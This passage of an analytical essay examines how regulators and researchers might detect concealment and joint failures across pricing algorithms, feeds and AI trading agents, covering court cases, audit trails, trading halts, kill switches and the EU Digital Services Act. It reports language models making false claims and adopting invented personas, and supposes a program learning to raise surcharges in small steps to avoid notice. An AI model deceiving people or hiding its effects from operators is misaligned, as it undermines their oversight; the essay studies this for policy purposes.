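The FTC argued that this amounted to charging some users a higher price and therefore proved that Meta had monopoly power. Boasberg disagreed because price discrimination shows only market power, the ability to charge more than an extra unit costs to supply, which nearly every business has to some degree. Cinemas give students discounts and airlines charge more for last-minute tickets even in competitive markets, so price discrimination doesn't prove that a company is a monopoly.

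That answers the legal question well, but the comparison with cinemas is imperfect. A cinema posts its student price, whereas Instagram users would have to compare screens to find out who gets more advertisements. Boasberg also found that Meta's advertisements had become more relevant as their number grew. That finding concerns users in general and doesn't show that the people who get the most advertisements get the most relevant ones.

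The prediction probably also reflects other companies' systems, because how much a person would cut back depends partly on what else is on her phone. Instagram may therefore show fewer advertisements to someone who starts to enjoy TikTok and more to someone with no appealing alternative. This can happen without any communication between the two companies.

Meta knows more than most operators about its users' other apps. For eighteen weeks, almost 50,000 people let it record how long they spent in each app on their phones. List used these records to show that time on Facebook and Instagram traded off most with time on YouTube, followed by TikTok. But the records don't show what YouTube recommended to these people, so even a company that pays for such a panel knows little about how other feeds affect its users.

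### What lawsuits and confessions can prove

Internal documents can show what prices and usage data cannot, such as whether a company expected its rivals to follow or its customers to object. The Zurich researchers' admission proves that covert AI persuasion took place on a large public forum. If the FTC proves its claims at trial, it will have shown that one of the world's largest retailers concealed how its systems set prices.

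This evidence doesn't show how common concealment is, because cases surface only when someone sues or confesses. Regulators choose cases that involve large companies and large sums, and they quote the most damaging sentences they find. Amazon objects that the FTC reviewed about 1.5 million pages in the advertising case but relies on a handful of simplified messages. A defendant can supply the context at trial, but most of the claims against Amazon have not reached trial.

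Concealment that began in 2025 may not appear in any court file yet, because lawsuits can come years after the conduct starts. The FTC sued over Nessie nine years after Amazon started using it and about four years after it stopped. The FTC sued over the alleged surcharge about seven years after it began. The Zurich experiment came to light within about six months, but only because the researchers reported it. A political campaign or company that ran the same accounts would have had little reason to report them.

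### Concealment that nobody ordered

Any concealment in these cases was a human decision. Amazon's staff allegedly chose when to pause Nessie and what to tell advertisers, and the Zurich researchers chose to use accounts that looked human. The researchers' instructions forbade the models to lie about facts but let them make up a persona with past experiences, so the models had permission for the false identities they invented. El and Zou's models made false claims despite instructions to stay truthful, which is closer to learned deception, but they misdescribed products to a simulated audience and did not hide their own activity.

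A system could learn to conceal its effects without having a concept of secrecy. Suppose a program sets an auction's surcharge and is rewarded for revenue. Advertisers lower their bids after a sudden increase but overlook small ones, so the program learns to raise the surcharge a little at a time. The FTC alleges that Amazon's staff did this deliberately before busy shopping days. A program could learn the same pattern by trial and error, and its operator might see only that revenue was rising.

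Court files are a poor place to look for a program that taught itself to avoid notice. To decide whether Nessie was unfair, Chun looks for an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason, and lawyers usually prove purpose with emails and minutes. A program that learned concealment on its own would leave neither, so the absence of such cases from these files is weak evidence that they don't occur. An experiment could provide stronger evidence by running a copy of the program with simulated advertisers who never react to sudden increases, and checking whether it still learns to raise the surcharge in small steps.

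## Who can observe the whole system

Court files appear years after the events and cover only the company that was sued. To catch a joint failure as it happens, someone needs a record of all the systems, a way to read it in time, and the authority to stop the activity. Financial markets have some of this, while feeds and chatbots have much less, although each operator holds plenty of its own data.

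| | US shares | Feeds in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the joint record | A database that stock exchanges and brokers supply | Nobody; each company holds its own |
| How soon regulators can read it | The next trading day | Yearly reports, and other data on request |
| Who can stop activity | Exchanges, automatically and all at once | The European Commission, usually one service at a time |

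### A record of every order

When share prices crashed in May 2010, no single database held the orders from every US exchange, and regulators took almost five months to publish their findings. In 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build such a database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It records each order for a share or share option and every later change, cancellation and trade. Firms began reporting in 2020. They must send each day's records by 8 a.m. on the next trading day and then have a few days to correct errors.

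The audit trail includes the cancelled orders that were missing from Kirilenko and colleagues' data, but it doesn't cover futures, where the 2010 crash began. Investigators of a similar crash would therefore still have to combine records from different regulators, which can cause long delays. After yields on US government bonds plunged and recovered within minutes in October 2014, five US agencies took nine months to publish a joint report.

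The trail also identifies accounts but not the software behind them. European rules in force since 2018 do require an investment firm's trade reports to include a code for any algorithm that made the decision or carried out the order, but each firm assigns its own codes. If forty firms rented the same language model, their reports would list it under forty unrelated codes, and a regulator could not tell from them that the firms shared a model.

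The main objections to the audit trail have been about privacy and its cost, which exceeds $200 million a year. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers. This does little harm to system-level monitoring, which needs a stable code for each customer but not a name. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's plan for dividing the cost between exchanges and brokers. The ruling is a bigger threat to monitoring, because a system without agreed funding is easy to cut back.

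### Stopping a market without knowing the cause

Exchanges can halt trading before they finish an investigation. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all US stock exchanges stop for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent they close for the day. The first two thresholds don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Futures on the index have matching price limits. Individual shares have narrower price bands, often 5 per cent either side of the recent average, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of a band.

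In 2010 the lowest threshold for a market-wide trading halt was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones average, which the crash did not reach. The S&P 500 fell about 8.6 per cent at its worst that afternoon, enough to trigger the first halt under today's rules.

Halts can also make things worse. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Traders were reluctant to buy a fund when they could not tell what the paused shares it held were worth. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading across the market after a 5 per cent move and closed the market after a 7 per cent move. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. One explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the 7 per cent threshold stopped them. An AI agent trained to limit losses could learn to do the same.

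Trading halts respond to sudden price movements, whatever the cause, so they work even when nobody knows which programs are involved. But they don't help when sellers' programs keep prices steadily too high.

### Central banks and AI agents

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, spoke about AI agents at a European Central Bank forum on 29 June 2026. Breeden (2026) noted in *Agents of change* that the length of software task that AI models could complete had gone from doubling every seven months in 2019 to every four months in 2024. She warned that agents trained in similar ways on similar data could all react alike to a shock and amplify it, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). She did not propose specific rules, but the Bank is exploring "kill switches" that could halt trading if AI models go wrong,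 according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September.

A switch could stop all trading, as existing halts do, or only trading by AI agents. Stopping only the agents would require knowing which orders are theirs, and it could remove buyers as well as sellers. For example, a falling market might have orders to sell 100 contracts and buy 80, with agents selling 40 and buying 45. Stopping the agents would leave orders to sell 60 and buy 35, so the shortage of buy orders would grow from 20 contracts to 25.

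Agents may also make decisions too quickly for traditional safeguards, including kill switches, a concern that members of a Bank of England group of AI practitioners discussed in February (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). A kill switch that needed a committee's approval would be little use in a market fall lasting seconds, so kill switches would probably need automatic triggers like those that exchanges already have.

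The Bank is also studying agents in a simulated market, where researchers can observe every participant and rerun the same day with one thing changed. Its partners are Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a comparison between portfolio managers that follow fixed rules and ones based on language models. The researchers want to learn how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more alike. According to a BIS project outline, they will also test ways to change the agents' behaviour. The project has not yet published results. Since risk rules mattered far more than model providers in Kohli's simulation, Project Logos would be most useful if it varied the rules as well as the models.

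One possible intervention is to change what agents optimize. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Breeden (2026) said the simulation work could explore how agents' objectives should take account of public policy. For instance, an agent could lose points for selling heavily when prices are already falling. If only one firm did this, rivals' agents would sell first, putting that firm's clients at a disadvantage, so the rule would have to cover every firm.

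The letter also reported that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk. A survey published in October 2026 by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, gives some idea of how much freedom firms allow their agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports these figures for firms that answered the full survey:

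| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acting within set restrictions | 46% |
| Acting with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey counts firms, so it doesn't measure what share of trading their agents carry out. The 2 per cent could include a small part of one small insurer or a large fund's main trading desk. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority also run the survey only every two years.

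In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that he saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Thirteen months later, he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and leave markets short of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes recent incidents as having shown how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". But the committee still considers agents' use in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter. The growing concern is therefore mostly about what agents could do, not evidence that they have already moved markets.

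The US position is similar. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave a speech on 16 November about how AI might affect financial stability. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he warned that traders relying on a few models with overlapping training data could respond to news in similar ways, and that agents might move deposits out of a struggling bank before anyone could react. He added that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of the Federal Reserve's survey contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. But the worries it lists are cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a slowdown in AI earnings, so the figure is weak evidence of concern about interacting agents.

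Barr also said that large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission. A bank that can't tell whom an agent represents can't report how many of its withdrawals came from agents using the same model. Reliably identifying agents therefore helps with monitoring the whole system as well as preventing fraud.

UK regulators can also look at shared suppliers. Under the critical third parties regime, the Treasury can bring a technology provider under financial regulators' oversight if a failure of its service would threaten financial stability. According to Breeden, the Treasury had not designated any providers by December 2025. The regime's stated purpose is to manage failures and disruptions, so it would not obviously cover a language model that works perfectly and gives a thousand funds the same advice.

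A stress test would address this more directly. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering one. The Bank could model it on an exercise that ended in 2024, in which it gave about 50 financial firms the same hypothetical shock, collected their planned responses, and then asked them to respond again to the combined effects. Firms that use agents could run them through the same two rounds. The second round is essential because testing each agent only against the original shock would miss any selling that other agents' sales caused.

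### Feeds assessed one at a time

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 is the most ambitious attempt to supervise feeds. Its strictest rules cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these companies must assess the risks their services pose, including to elections, children and mental health, act to reduce those risks, and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

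The Act mostly treats each service separately. If five apps each show a teenager a dozen videos about extreme dieting every week, each company might reasonably consider that a small number, even though she is shown 60 in total. No company has to find out what the other four are showing her, and none could easily do so.

Combining the companies' reports doesn't solve this. Suppose two apps have the same 1,000 teenage users, and each reports that 300 of them are heavily exposed to such videos. The number heavily exposed on both could be anywhere from 0 to 300. The Act also requires a yearly overview of the most prominent risks across large services, which can show that a problem is common to several apps but not how many people it affects on more than one of them.

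Approved researchers have been able to apply for companies' internal data under the Act since 29 October 2025. They can ask several companies, but each identifies its users differently, and matching one person's records would usually require that person's help. Researchers could study some joint effects without matching records. After a TikTok outage, for example, they could use daily totals from YouTube to check whether its software began recommending different videos to everyone after TikTok's users arrived. The outage studies in the Meta case measured time spent, not changes in what the feeds recommended.

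Even access to public data has been contentious. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome for researchers. In December it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers.

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, citing features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. Changing TikTok alone might not help users much if they moved to similar feeds, as many US teenagers did during TikTok's 2025 shutdown. To judge a remedy for one app, the Commission would need to measure users' sleep and the total time they spend on all such apps.

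The Commission can sometimes stop a feature quickly. In April 2024 it threatened to suspend a TikTok program that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok withdrew the program in the EU two days later. During a serious threat to public security or health, the Commission can also require several large services to act at once. This is the closest feeds come to a market-wide halt, but no threshold triggers it automatically. The Commission must first establish that a crisis exists, and a slow decline in users' attention spans probably wouldn't qualify.

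### Recording several apps on one device

Researchers can bypass the companies by recording what reaches a person's screen. In Stanford University's Human Screenome Project, software takes a screenshot every five seconds while a volunteer's phone is on. Someone who uses a phone for five hours a day produces 3,600 images, and a thousand such people produce 108 million a month. The National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University asks volunteers to install software that records parts of their online activity across sites and apps.

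Such panels can count the teenager's 60 dieting videos across apps and show the order of events, such as a chatbot's advice followed by an advertisement for the same product. They can't show which candidate videos a feed left out, or what it was optimizing. Meta's panel had almost 50,000 people, but it recorded only time in each app, and Meta is one of the companies involved.

Volunteers may differ from other people, and a panel that only watches can't establish cause. Someone who feels low may both watch more videos and ask a chatbot for comfort. Researchers would need to change people's feeds at random, and testing a joint effect takes many more people than testing one feed. If they alter both of two feeds, only one or neither, the joint effect is

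(both − first only) − (second only − neither)

With groups of equal size, the margin of error for the joint effect is twice that for the effect of altering one feed. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of people, so if 1,000 people are enough to detect one feed's effect, detecting a joint effect of the same size takes 4,000. Detecting a joint effect half as large takes 16,000.

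Screenshots also capture messages from friends who never agreed to take part. Software on the phone could reduce each image to a few labels, such as "dieting video, 20 seconds", and delete the original. This protects friends better, but researchers must decide in advance what to look for and can't check the original images later.

Incident databases are cheaper. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. One entry, *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and covers Breeden's June speech, although nothing had gone wrong. The monitor also accepts hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, so the number of entries partly reflects how much the press is writing about AI. A database built from news is also poorly suited to joint effects that develop slowly,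 because they don't happen on a particular day and there is no single company to name.

### Registers and licences

Chiodo and Müller propose that governments register algorithmic systems, license their deployment and require better monitoring. With a register, the German petrol researchers could have seen which stations used pricing software and whether neighbouring stations used the same program. A useful entry would list the system's operator and supplier, its measured target, the data it uses and the dates of major updates.

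Companies could provide all these details without publishing code, though they would object that the details reveal trade secrets. European investment firms already have to tell regulators if they use algorithmic trading and provide details of their systems on request. The stronger objection is that a public register could help rivals coordinate, as Germany's public petrol prices may have done. Regulators could therefore keep sensitive entries confidential and publish only totals.

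Licensing is harder to justify. Chiodo and Müller argue that halving the number of systems would cut their interactions to about a quarter. With n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the arithmetic is nearly right:

| Number of systems | Possible pairs | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 17% |
| 10 → 5 | 45 → 10 | 22% |
| 100 → 50 | 4,950 → 1,225 | 25% |

The result holds even if only some pairs interact. If a government removed a random half of 100 systems, any given pair would have about a one in four chance of remaining, so roughly a quarter of the interactions would remain on average. But a licensing office would not choose at random, and it might well refuse small newcomers and approve the established companies whose systems affect the most people.

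Counting pairs of systems also ignores where users go when a system closes. If ten equally popular feeds share people's time, two randomly chosen minutes of viewing have a 90 per cent chance of coming from different feeds. If five of the feeds close and their users spread evenly across the other five, the number of pairs falls from 45 to 10, but the chance falls only to 80 per cent.

The remaining systems would also be larger, so each company's mistakes would do more damage, as in Kohli's simulation of false news. Even two systems can cause problems together, as happened with the fly book. A licensing rule aimed at large companies would not have covered either bookseller. Requiring price limits and alarms in the pricing software sold to thousands of shops would cover small sellers without the need to license each one.

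The 2026 Singapore Consensus focuses instead on what researchers still need to invent. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote it with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of Meta, ByteDance, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its priorities for monitoring the AI "ecosystem" include watching groups of deployed agents for coordinated misuse, authenticating agents so that people can trace their actions, and identifying vulnerable users. A companion report adds ten principles for managing agents, including multi-agent stability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than some other practices.

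Tracing agents would help with the problem Barr described and make a register more reliable. Watching for coordinated misuse is less relevant to rival feeds, which may involve neither misuse nor coordination. A chatbot company that identifies a vulnerable user by monitoring its own service would not learn that three other apps were making her worse. The document is a research agenda and creates no duty to share such information.

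### Coordination or the same news?

A complete record would still be hard to interpret, because systems can act together without reacting to each other. For example, two trading agents might operate for 1,000 days, 100 of which bring bad news. Each agent independently sells on 80 per cent of bad-news days and 5 per cent of the others.

| | Days both sell | Days both would sell if their sales were unrelated |
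|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 days | 66 | 16 |
| 100 bad-news days | 64 | 64 |
| 900 other days | 2 | 2 |

Over the whole period, the agents sell together four times as often as unrelated agents would. Once a supervisor separates the days by news, this excess disappears. Real supervisors can't separate the days this cleanly, because agents read different sources and the news may be about a price fall that one of the agents caused.

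A better test is to find an event that directly affects only one system, such as an outage or a software update, and check whether the others change. Tran and Yu did this in simulated markets by forcing one seller to cut its price. In real markets and on real phones, a register of update dates would give researchers many such events if companies didn't all update at once. Researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that a company timed its update in response to a rival's behaviour.

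Some decisions can be made before this test is done. For example, an exchange can halt a falling market whether or not the systems were reacting to each other. But a regulator needs to know whether they were before it fines companies for collusion or orders one of them to change its software.
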